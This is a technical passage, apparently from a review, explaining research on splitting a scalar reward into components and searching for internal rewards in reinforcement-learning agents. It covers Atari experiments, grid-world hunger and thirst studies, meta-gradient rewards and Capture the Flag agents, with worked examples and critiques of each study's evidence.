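If the reward is 10 and the two outputs are 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the components are about 8.8 and 1.2. The components add up to the external reward whatever the network has learned. The softmax also rules out many splits, because no share can be negative. For example, if the forager's food lay on the hot tile, the network could never recover the −3 from the total.

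Training then has two aims. The agent should be able to obtain each component without the others, and no component should be trivial, such as one that is 0 everywhere. To measure this, Grimm and Singh train a separate policy for each component. Let U(i, j) be the value of component i to an agent that follows the best policy for component j. Then, averaging over starting states,

J_nontrivial = the sum of U(i, i) over all components

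J_independent = the sum of U(i, j) over all pairs where i and j differ

and the method looks for the split with the highest J_nontrivial − J_independent. (The name J_independent is a little misleading, since it measures overlap and should be low.)

Suppose a forager stands halfway between two patches of food, each worth 10, and has time to visit only one. The table ignores discounting.

| Split | Value under own policy | Value under the other policy | Score |
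|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each patch in each component | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 0 |
| Both patches in one component | 10 + 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| One patch in each component | 10 + 10 | 0 + 0 | 20 |

The middle row has a range because the policy for an empty component has no reward to maximize, so the agent may or may not reach the food by chance.

The best policies depend on the split, and the score of a split depends on the policies, so Grimm and Singh train both together. The program picks one component at random, acts mostly on that component's current policy, and stores what happens. It then divides the stored rewards according to the current split and uses the results to update every policy. Each policy comes from a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Next, the program restarts the game from some of the stored states and runs every policy for 10 steps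 from each one. It estimates the split's score from the components collected on these runs and adjusts the splitting network to raise that score. This cycle continues for 10 million steps.

The need for restarts is a serious practical limit. A game emulator can reload a saved state any number of times, but a robot that has just dropped a cup can't go back ten seconds and try a different policy.

### Corners, collapsed runs and screen locations

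The first test used a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. When the agent reached a corner, it jumped to a random square. With four components, each corner got its own. With three, the two top corners shared a component and the bottom corners had one each. With two, each component covered half of the grid. These divisions are sensible, but the experimenters chose the number of components, and that number determined what counted as a separate concern. Because the grid is symmetric, dividing it into left and right must score exactly as well as dividing it into top and bottom.

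Grimm and Singh show two failed runs. One put all four corners into a single component, and the other put three corners in one component and the fourth in a second. They explain that a component can shrink to zero before its policy has learned to collect any reward. The policy then has nothing to learn from, so the component stays at zero.

To prevent this, they gave extra weight in J_nontrivial to whichever component had the lowest value, which made the problem much less common. They also trained four splits for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score. This is legitimate because it doesn't require knowing the designer's categories, but it quadruples the training, and the Atari results describe the best of four runs rather than a typical one. The learning curves average four further runs that all used the chosen split, so they don't show how much the splits varied.

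The Atari tests used *Pacman*, *Seaquest* and *Assault*, with two, three, five or eight components. Grimm and Singh proved that, under certain conditions, the best split gives each reward entirely to one component, and they call such a split saturated. Their saturation score is

(largest share − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

which is 0 for equal shares and 1 when one component gets everything. With two components and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.8. The averages ranged from 0.940, for five components in *Seaquest*, to 0.995, for two in *Assault*.

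So the splits were very clean, but saturation doesn't measure whether rewards of the same kind go to the same component. For example, an agent would score a perfect 1 if it sorted its rewards by whether the submarine was in an odd or even column of pixels.

Grimm and Singh ran a random policy for 100,000 steps to find out what each component rewarded. Whenever a component gave reward, they recorded the position of the submarine, Pacman or, in *Assault*, the player's laser. Each component generally gave reward in its own region of the screen, most clearly when there were only a few components. They conclude that location played a significant role in how the reward was split.

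The criterion itself encourages this, because rewards that an agent can obtain independently need not match the designer's categories. Suppose each of the forager's two patches holds nuts worth 5 and berries worth 5, and the forager eats both on arrival. A designer who cares about nutrition would recognise a split into nuts and berries. But an agent that goes for nuts gets the berries too, so this split scores 0, just like the arbitrary halves in the table. A split into west patch and east patch scores 20.

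Two details of the experiments probably added to the effect. The program measured independence over only 10 steps, and in that time almost any two distant events are independent. It also clipped every reward to between 0 and 1. This removed all penalties, so a drive like the forager's aversion to heat could not have appeared, and it made all scores of one point or more equal.

One of Grimm and Singh's theorems connects the criterion to the places that the policies visit. Assume that no reward is negative and that component i is worth more under its own policy than under policy j by at least C. Then the two policies must differ in how often they visit each state by at least

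(1 − γ)·C / (2·R_max)

where R_max is the largest reward, and the difference runs from 0 for identical visits to 1 for no overlap. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1. With C = 20, which is a large gap, the guaranteed difference is 0.01 × 20 / 2 = 0.1, so the policies could still share 90% of their visits. Even the largest possible gap, 100, guarantees only 0.5. In their conclusion, Grimm and Singh describe the policies as occupying "non-overlapping states", which is more than the theorem supports. The screen maps are better evidence.

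They also built a new agent that chose one of the learned policies at each step and took the action it recommended. In *Seaquest* and *Assault*, its score rose faster than an ordinary deep Q-network's but levelled off lower. In *Pacman*, the results were mixed. The lower ceiling isn't surprising, because the new agent could only take actions that one of its policies recommended. The faster start is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policies came from 10 million steps of earlier training on the same game.

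In a further test, only rewards collected in one part of the screen counted. The new agent again learned faster in *Seaquest* and *Assault*, and this time it ended up performing about as well as the ordinary one. But the test suited components that already divide the screen into regions, because it changed the reward by region. Making sharks worth less and divers worth more would have better tested whether the components corresponded to what earned the points.

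### Splitting a forecast of the score

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided restarts by splitting the agent's forecast of its future reward. An action's return is the discounted sum of future rewards. An ordinary agent estimates the average return of each action, while a distributional agent estimates a probability for each possible return. Their agent, DRDRL, outputs one distribution for each component, combines them into a distribution for the total, and trains the combined distribution on the rewards it receives.

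Convolution combines the distributions by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to reach each total. Suppose component A returns 0 or 1 with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and component B returns 0 or 1 with probabilities (0.8, 0.2). If they are independent, the total is 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for a total of 1. Swapping A and B gives the same result, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

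Swapping the labels once would do no harm. But the agent could also swap them in only some situations, so that A covered sharks on one screen and divers on the next, and still forecast the total just as well. Lin and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, because components that read the same features of the screen were hard to keep apart. Giving each component its own portion of the features wasn't enough. They succeeded by giving each component a fixed label as an extra input and multiplying the features by a learned encoding of that label, which makes it easier for the component to keep one role throughout the game.

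The independence assumption is usually false. In *Seaquest*, a submarine that runs out of oxygen loses its future points from both sharks and divers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem but keep the assumption, because a version that modelled the dependence performed much worse.

A component that always returned 0 could still fit the data if the other one predicted the whole return. To discourage this, Lin and colleagues added a disentanglement term. For each pair of components, the program finds the action with the highest expected return under each. It then compares the forecasts of the total return after the two actions, using a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions become less alike. Training gives a small bonus, with a weight of 0.0001, for a greater difference, so DRDRL favors components whose best actions have different consequences.

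Lin and colleagues chose six Atari games with several sources of reward and trained DRDRL agents with two or three reward components, using three random seeds for each. They compared these agents with Rainbow, which they had used as the basis for DRDRL. Rainbow combines several improvements to deep Q-learning and was a leading agent at the time. DRDRL learned better than Rainbow in all six games. Three components did better than two in *Seaquest* and *UpNDown*, but not in *Gopher* or *Asterix*. Scores were clearly worse without the disentanglement term.

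This is a fairer test of the benefit than Grimm and Singh's experiment, because both agents learned from scratch and their networks had the same capacity. Three seeds and six chosen games are still a small basis for a general claim.

In *Seaquest*, one component dominated when the submarine was near the surface, rescuing divers and refilling its oxygen, and the other dominated when it was shooting sharks. When the researchers ran a policy for each component alone, the first kept the submarine near the top of the screen, while the second hunted sharks and soon ran out of oxygen.

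Of the results in this group, this one most resembles a split into drives. The first component seems to combine a source of points with staying alive, which a designer might well recognise as a concern. But location could also explain this result, since the submarine takes on oxygen at the surface and shoots most of its sharks below. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by placing a shark near the surface and checking which component rises when the submarine hits it.

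### Components that depend on different things

*RD2*, the next paper by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), bases the split on the information an agent needs to predict each component. Its toy example is a grid with a treasure worth +2 and a moving monster worth −2. The state has six coordinates, two each for the agent, the treasure and the monster. To predict the treasure reward, the agent needs only its own coordinates and the treasure's, and to predict the monster penalty, only its own and the monster's.

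RD2 searches for a split in which each component uses as little information as possible, but includes some that the others don't use. The formal definition measures information by entropy, but counting coordinates is enough to show how it works here.

| First component | Second component | Coordinates used | Does each use something the other doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | Monster | 4 + 4 | Yes |
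| Half the reward | Half the reward | 6 + 6 | No |
| The whole reward | Nothing | 6 + 0 | No |
| Monster and half the treasure | Half the treasure | 6 + 4 | No |

Economy alone would pick the third row, which uses the fewest coordinates, so the second requirement is essential.

Each component has a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its input features. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the squared error between the external reward and the sum of the components. The second grows with the size of the masks, and the third falls when a feature's mask value is near 1 for one component and near 0 for another.

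These rules still allow more than one split. Both components use the agent's position, so any amount that depends only on that position can be subtracted from one and added to the other. Lin and colleagues note that several splits can satisfy their definition, though their example, swapping the two components, is harmless.

In the experiment, RD2's predictions were close to the true values. Given only the total, it predicted 1.85 and 0.13 when the agent found the treasure, where the true values were 2 and 0. In the hardest case, the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, for a total of 0. RD2 predicted 1.92 and −1.84, which distinguished this case from a step on which nothing happened. Grimm and Singh's softmax could not have distinguished the two, because it divides the total into shares, and every share of 0 is 0.

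Of the three experiments, this one best demonstrates that an agent can recover a designer's components from their sum, because the researchers knew the true components and withheld them from the agent. But they also supplied a good deal of structure. The agent had exactly two components to fill, and its inputs listed the treasure and the monster separately, so finding the right split amounted to sorting six coordinates.

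The method would fail for the forager at the junction. Its food and hot tile never move, so both rewards depend only on where the forager stands, and neither component can use information that the other doesn't. A temperature sensor in the forager's foot would again make the split possible.

For Atari, the program computes the features and masks from the screen image. The table shows the components RD2 predicted for two examples of each event, in the units Lin and colleagues report.

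| Game and event | Reward | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UpNDown*, jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68, 1.98 | 0.34, 0.03 |
| *UpNDown*, hitting a flag | 3 | 0.13, 0.35 | 2.85, 2.78 |
| *Gopher*, filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| *Gopher*, catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.21, 0.24 | 0.61, 0.59 |

The split in *UpNDown* closely matches the game's rules, but in *Gopher*, about a quarter of the reward for catching a gopher ends up in the component for holes. If a designer halved the weight on the gopher component, the agent would value one such catch at about 0.52 instead of 0.4, because the 0.61 in the gopher component would fall to 0.305 while the 0.21 in the hole component would stay the same.

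Both games are also easier to split because the size of the reward identifies the event. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) splits the scores of these two games and four others with fixed rules based on the number of points. In *AirRaid*, for instance, scores of 100, 75, 50 and 25 each go to a separate component. The rules come from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021). RD2 had to predict its components from the image, which is harder than looking them up. Even so, two events worth the same number of points would have been a harder test.

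### Why faster learning is not enough

Q-learning with RD2 started more slowly than Rainbow and DRDRL because its early components were noisy, but then learned much faster than either. NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference where RD2 appeared, published reviews with the paper. One reviewer was sceptical about the size of the lead over Rainbow and called the choice of games non-standard, but later accepted the reply about the games and raised the paper's score. Another asked what would happen with more components than sources of reward. This question matters a good deal for an agent that has to split its reward without help, because it wouldn't know how many concerns its designer had.

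A reviewer also called RD2 "dynamics-blind" because its criterion ignores how the world changes from one step to the next. This is fair, and it explains why RD2 can separate nuts from berries better than Grimm and Singh's method. If the two foods look different, their rewards depend on different features, even if the forager always eats them together. But if two of the designer's concerns depend on exactly the same features, the dynamics may be the only way to tell them apart.

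Components can be useful without being meaningful, so faster learning doesn't show which components are meaningful. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) prove that a broad family of agents still learns the best policy when the designer splits the reward by sign, by size or even into weighted copies of itself. They caution that a single component's value estimate has no particular meaning until the agent combines it with the rest.

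One such agent, tested on 55 Atari games, separated negative rewards from the rest and learned the value of each group on a scale that magnifies small values. On average, it scored higher than most of the agents it was compared with and about the same as Rainbow. Much of the gain probably comes from the change of scale, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of splitting alone. But it shows that an agent can score well even if its components don't match concerns that anyone has.

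The evidence that the DRDRL and RD2 components are meaningful therefore rests on the examples from play and on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Seaquest*, one DRDRL component's map highlighted the oxygen gauge and the other's highlighted sharks. The RD2 maps separated flags from cars and the ground from the gopher. But Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such maps can mislead. They cite a study of *Breakout*, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Saliency maps had suggested that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall, but the highlighted pattern vanished when experimenters mirrored the bricks near a tunnel, which was evidence against that interpretation. Moving the sharks or hiding the oxygen gauge would similarly test the *Seaquest*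 components.

### After the Atari experiments

These Atari results show what agents from 2019 and 2020 could do on a few selected games, but they don't measure how well a current system would split its reward.

Lu and colleagues extended RD2's approach. They look for features that are sufficient to predict each component, contain as little else as possible, and carry little information about the other components. Their framework allows for unknown components, but in the experiments they report where agents learn to act, the components are known. They explain that learning the split and the policy together can lead to a vicious circle, where poor features produce a poor policy that collects uninformative experience. They leave that problem to future work.

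Other research disentangles something other than the external reward. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019), the agent first practises reaching goals it generates itself, with no reward from the environment, and then reuses what it has learned on tasks that people set. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an internal reward that is already a sum, with terms for each part of the state, so the split did not have to be discovered. Giving each part its own value function made learning faster and steadier. *CausalDreamer* (2026) leaves the reward whole and divides the agent's representation of the world into four groups, according to whether the agent can control something and whether it affects reward.

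More data or outside knowledge can also make the problem easier. *LOD* (2025) uses rewards from several agents, so it has more than one number per step to work with. It treats each agent's rewards over time as a different weighted sum of the same hidden factors, and looks for these shared objectives. *Latent Reward* (2024) treats the external reward as a summary of several hidden aspects of performance, such as cost and efficiency, and uses a language model to help find them.

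*TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the reward function's code and a description of the system, and asks it to return named components. This is much easier than the Atari agents' task, because the code usually contains the terms the designer added together. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language-model agents, splits the reward according to a fixed list of subtasks, so the agent doesn't have to work out the categories.

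## Experiments that search for an internal reward

The Atari agents had to split their reward into parts that added up to the original. Other researchers dropped that requirement and let a search choose any internal reward, as long as an agent that learned from it did well on the designer's measure. The winning reward may not look much like the designer's measure, and it can make an agent seek things the designer never scored.

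### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) described the problem in terms of an animal and its evolutionary fitness. They start with a learning agent, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions, and a fitness measure F that gives a number to a whole lifetime. To test a candidate r, they put the agent in an environment, let it learn from r until it dies, and record its fitness. They repeat this in other environments and take the average. The optimal reward is then

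r* = the candidate r with the highest average F(h)

where h is the life history of an agent that learned from r. Two processes are at work here. The agent changes its behaviour to get more r, and an outer loop changes r to get more F. The agent never learns from F directly.

Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) restates this for a designer instead of evolution, so F becomes the designer's own measure of success. Sorg notes that, by definition, the best candidate can't do worse than F if the candidates include F. This guarantee doesn't establish how large the gain will be or how much work the search will take.

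### A world where only food counts

The best-known example from 2009 is a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations change only between environments. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so a drink lasts about ten steps. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness increases by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing.

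The agent lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which leaves four numbers to choose between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations. For each one, they tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result, so a reward couldn't lose just because of unsuitable settings. This was the winner:

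| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends most of its life hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although the fitness measure ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward penalised thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but they made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

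The food-only reward is a good control. It could take one value when the agent had just eaten and any other value the rest of the time, including a small negative one. Value estimates start near zero, so with a small negative reward, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, and so the agent explores. Since the food-only reward could also encourage exploration, this benefit doesn't explain why the thirst penalty helped. The differences in fitness between the types of reward were highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

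An ordinary value function can, in principle, learn that drinking makes eating possible, but the thirst penalty saves the agent from having to discover this in each new life. The reward encodes that water matters, which is true in every environment, and the value function learns where the water is in the current one. By the end, the agent walked back and forth between the two corners.

This experiment comes close to the fair test of self-made drives proposed earlier, since the food-only agent had the same lifetime to learn. But the winning reward came from a search over thousands of earlier lifetimes, so the agent that used it benefited from much more practice in total.

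It is less clear whether the agent ended up with two drives. It certainly had a lasting concern with thirst. But if its reward were the sum of a hunger component and a thirst component, thirst would change the total by the same amount whether the agent was hungry or not. In the table, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 for a hungry agent and raises it by 0.5 for one that has just eaten. The second figure probably matters little, since the agent is rarely in that state. Singh and colleagues describe the result as a single function that combines two aspects, which seems right.

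They also chose hunger and thirst as the inputs to the reward. The search found that thirst was worth penalising, and by how much, but it didn't have to pick out thirst from everything else the agent could sense.

### Boxes and worms

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), which both sides of the debate about scalar reward cite, applied the same method to curiosity. In one world, food is inside two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In the harder version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in the first half can raise its fitness.

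The best of 54,000 candidate rewards for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore earned the agent 0.04 more than doing nothing, even with no food inside. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and it could eat as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best food-only reward started learning about boxes only then.

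A potential-based hint, like those in the predator experiment, would not help much here. Singh and colleagues explain that such a hint amounts to giving the agent different starting values, which it gradually unlearns. The agent's interest in boxes has to last through 10,000 steps without a meal.

Their other world has three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm unless it is on the same square, and it has no memory of which corridors it has just checked. It builds a model of the world from what it sees, and plans with that model. Its reward is

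β₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action on the same square. The second term pays the agent to do things it hasn't done recently. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
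| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The food-only agent does worse than chance because its model wrongly predicts a worm where it has found them before, and it gets stuck. The fairest comparison is therefore with random movement, and the agent with the best reward collects nearly seven times as many worms as an agent that moves at random. That best reward gives 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89 for an action the agent hasn't taken for ten steps, about six times as much as for a worm, even though the designer wanted only worms.

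### Why the best reward depends on the agent

A perfect learner would do best by simply maximising what the designer wants. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a good internal reward makes up for something the agent can't do. The worm-hunting agent can't remember where it has been, and a reward for novelty partly compensates for that. Over longer runs in the same world, an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115 worms per step. The agent with the best internal reward ate 0.075, about two thirds as many, despite its faulty model.

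To test the idea, Sorg and colleagues made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. From the worst starting position, an agent needs to look 8 steps ahead to see that it will reach the worm. They then searched for the best mix of food and novelty at each planning depth. At depth 0, the agent moves at random whatever its reward, so no reward can help. At depths of 8 or more, the designer's reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

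They conjecture that this holds in general, and that internal rewards help less as agents become less limited. If they are right, the benefit would be greatest for agents of middling ability, and there would be less reason to hope that advanced agents will develop drives because drives are useful. But an agent in the real world will always have some limits, so the conjecture doesn't rule out useful drives in very capable systems.

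The next experiment, set in the Dark Room world, used an agent with a different weakness. Its location sensor gives the same reading on two squares in the middle. The agent enters the middle, comes out on the side it started from, and keeps trying, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues gave the agent three possible sources of reward: food, the size of its model's recent errors, and a bonus for rarely tried actions that fades with experience. The search produced weights of 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, respectively. Because the weight on errors was negative, the agent learned to avoid places that its model predicted badly, and took the long way round.

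They also tested these weights in a second world, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm and the model can't represent the wind. The table shows the number of worms eaten per step.

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Food only | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Best for the Dark Room | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Best for the windy world | 0.090 | 0.081 |
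| Best possible while avoiding the trouble spot | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world. That makes sense if the reward corrects for a weakness of the agent, because the agent had the same weakness in both worlds. Two small worlds aren't enough to establish how far this extends, and people wrote all three terms. But the aversion to bad predictions is a recognisable drive unrelated to what the designer scored.

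### When the reward contradicts the designer

Sorg reports a more awkward case in his thesis. The agent can eat worms, which the designer values at 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, which the designer values at 1.0. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for agents with lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

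For the shortest lifetimes, the best reward slightly favoured worms and ignored fish. In lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it. The best reward then strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, even though the designer valued fish most. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. An agent with the best version of the designer's own reward needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps to benefit from fishing.

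The switch also came later when the agent acted at random more often, because it might then eat the bait by chance. So the best reward could change even when the world and the designer's wishes stayed the same.

The planning experiment could not show what happens when an agent keeps a reward that suited an earlier version of itself, because Sorg and colleagues ran a new search for each planning depth. In the fishing world, however, Sorg compared how agents with the rewards for lifetimes of 25,000 and 26,000 steps performed over time. The first agent kept eating worms at a steady, low rate. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish and had overtaken the first by step 26,000. If a designer extended the first agent's life, its once-useful dislike of fish would hold it back.

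Drives from this kind of search can therefore differ from the designer's objectives, even when the search works perfectly. The outer loop selects a reward for its results in a particular agent over a particular lifetime, whether or not the designer would recognise that reward.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying every candidate is practical when a reward consists of two or four numbers, but not when it is a neural network. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used gradients instead. Their agent learns its policy from the external reward plus an internal reward produced by a second network. After each policy update, the method calculates how a small change in the internal reward would have changed that update, and how this would have affected the external reward. It then adjusts the internal reward in the direction that would have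 increased the external reward. Researchers call this gradient a meta-gradient because it is calculated through the agent's own learning step.

A case with two actions, A and B, shows how it works. The external reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the agent also gives itself a bonus b for choosing A, which starts at 0. The agent picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the number it adjusts as it learns. At the start, θ is 0 and p is 0.5.

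The agent's average reward, including the bonus, is p(1 + b). At p = 0.5, the probability rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per unit of θ, so a learning step of size 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.25(1 + b). Each unit of bonus adds 0.25 to θ.

The outer step counts only the external reward, whose average is just p. Since p rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, and θ rises by 0.25 per unit of bonus, the external return rises by

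0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

per unit of bonus. (This uses the slope at the starting policy. After the update p is about 0.562, the slope is 0.246, and the figure is 0.0615.) The result is positive, so the method raises the bonus to about 0.06, and the next update will push the agent a little harder towards A.

The same calculation for a bonus on B gives −0.0625, so the method would lower it. In this example, only the difference between the two bonuses affects learning. An agent that likes A and one that dislikes B therefore learn in exactly the same way, and the outer loop gives no basis for choosing between the two descriptions, which is another form of the ambiguity in splitting a reward.

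The bonus on A also has the same effect as a larger learning step, since a step of size 1 + b would produce 0.25(1 + b) without any bonus. An internal reward could therefore improve an agent partly by correcting a poorly chosen learning rate, without giving it anything like a new concern.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games and several simulated robots. In most of them, it did better than training on the external reward alone. For the Atari games, they ran each agent five times for 50 million steps and also compared their agent with one that received a constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tried six values of one extra setting and four of another and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agent kept its existing settings. The network gives the agent one extra number for each situation and action, with no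 separate parts that could be called drives.

### Rewards that carry over between lives

The 2018 method adjusts the reward while a single agent learns a single task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) returns to the original idea of adjusting it over many lifetimes. Every new agent starts with a random policy and inherits only the reward function. It trains on this internal reward alone, and the outer loop adjusts the reward to raise the total external reward over a whole life, which can include hundreds of episodes. The reward network takes the agent's full history in that life as input, so it can reward an action early on and penalise the same action later.

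In the simplest test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for all 200 episodes of its life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Standard curiosity bonuses kept rewarding the agent for exploring after there was nothing left to find.

Another world had three objects, A, B and C. In each life, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C once each, and then return to whichever was better. When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current favourite a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt faster.

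In the version with the most striking result, the objects were boxes and the agent needed a key to open them. The key had an external reward of 0. Agents with only the external reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as a strategy designed by hand. The key acquired a value that the designer had not given it, as water did in the grid world. But here no one had listed "has the key" as an input to the reward, and there were more than 3 billion possible states, so the network had much more to learn.

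The learned rewards also worked for agents unlike those that had produced them. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls or added diagonal moves, new agents could still learn from the old reward, because it depended on where the agent went rather than which action it took. The reward also helped agents that used Q-learning, although it had developed with a different learning algorithm. For comparison, they trained RL², a method that passes on a policy instead of a reward. RL² did better when nothing changed, since its agents could already move around, but it did badly when the controls were reversed.

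This need not contradict Sorg, who found that the best reward depended on details such as how often the agent acted at random. Most of what Zheng and colleagues' rewards contain is information about the world, for instance that there is only one goal, or that boxes need a key. Any untrained agent lacks this information, whatever algorithm it uses. A reward for novelty that makes up for an agent's lack of memory should transfer less well to an agent that has memory.

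The output is still a single number at each step. An observer can reasonably describe the agent as first curious and then greedy, but the reward has no curiosity component that someone could reduce without changing the rest.

### Many weights from one result

The clearest case of several drives growing out of one outcome comes from a video game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent takes thousands of actions in a match, so it can learn very little from a single win or loss at the end about which actions were good.

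The game's scoreboard also records points for particular events, such as capturing a flag. Each agent had its own rule for turning these points into internal reward, so the same event could give one agent a large reward and another very little. The agents learned their policies from this internal reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. An outer loop compared the agents by their match results and replaced weak ones with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' reward rules and settings such as the learning rate. Thirty agents evolved together, playing with and against one another.

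The trained agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. After practising against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours, two professional games testers still won only 25% of their games. The agents reacted faster at short range and aimed better, but when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, they still won more often than the humans.

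Agents trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. Agents trained on a hand-tuned reward learned, but stopped improving before they reached the level of strong humans. This comparison suggests that evolved rewards work better than hand-tuned ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the best agents also had a more elaborate network and trained in a varied population.

These agents fit the definition of several drives better than the others. Each reward rule assigns separate values to different lasting concerns, and match results alone determined those values. But the scoreboard provided the list of events, so the agents received more than one bit of information per match and didn't have to invent the categories. The table compares what people supplied in each experiment with what the experiment produced.

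| Experiment | What people supplied | The internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | Hunger and thirst signals | One function of both, which isn't a sum |
| Hidden worms | Food and novelty terms | Weighted sum of two terms |
| Dark Room | Food, model-error and rarity terms | Weighted sum of three terms |
| Atari, by gradient | A network with one output | One number, added to the external reward |
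| Key and boxes | A network with one output and a memory | One number, used in place of the external reward |
| Capture the Flag | A list of scoring events | Different values for different events |

In the experiments with several recognisable drives, people had named the drives in advance, and the search only set their strengths. The search returned a single number, which nobody had divided into drives, when it was free to design the reward itself. None of the experiments combines this freedom with several recognisable drives.

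Capture the Flag also shares a limitation with Go from the argument over scalar reward, because the designers had no separate wishes for the agents to recover. If winning had depended on a hidden mixture of, for example, captures and good sportsmanship, the match results would have selected whatever values produced the best mixture. Those values could have matched the two wishes, or each could have combined parts of both.

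### Rewards that suit only one learner

People also search for rewards, usually by trial and error. A measure that matches the task exactly often gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that agents find such measures hard to learn from. Developers therefore write a more helpful reward, then act as the outer loop by training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the reward.

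In computational experiments, Booth and her colleagues confirmed that this process can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. The reward works well with the learner the developer used but may work badly with another. They then observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study and found the same problem.

The experts also tended to make the mistake of rewarding each action according to how good it was in each situation, although a learning agent maximises the *total* reward over time. Suppose a designer gives the forager 3 for eating and 0.5 for each step it spends next to the food. These numbers look sensible because eating is the better action. But with γ at 0.9, standing next to the food for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the forager will never eat. An automated outer loop would reject this reward as soon as it measured the forager's score. But it would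 not protect against overfitting, because it scores every reward with the same learner and cannot detect that another learner would do badly.

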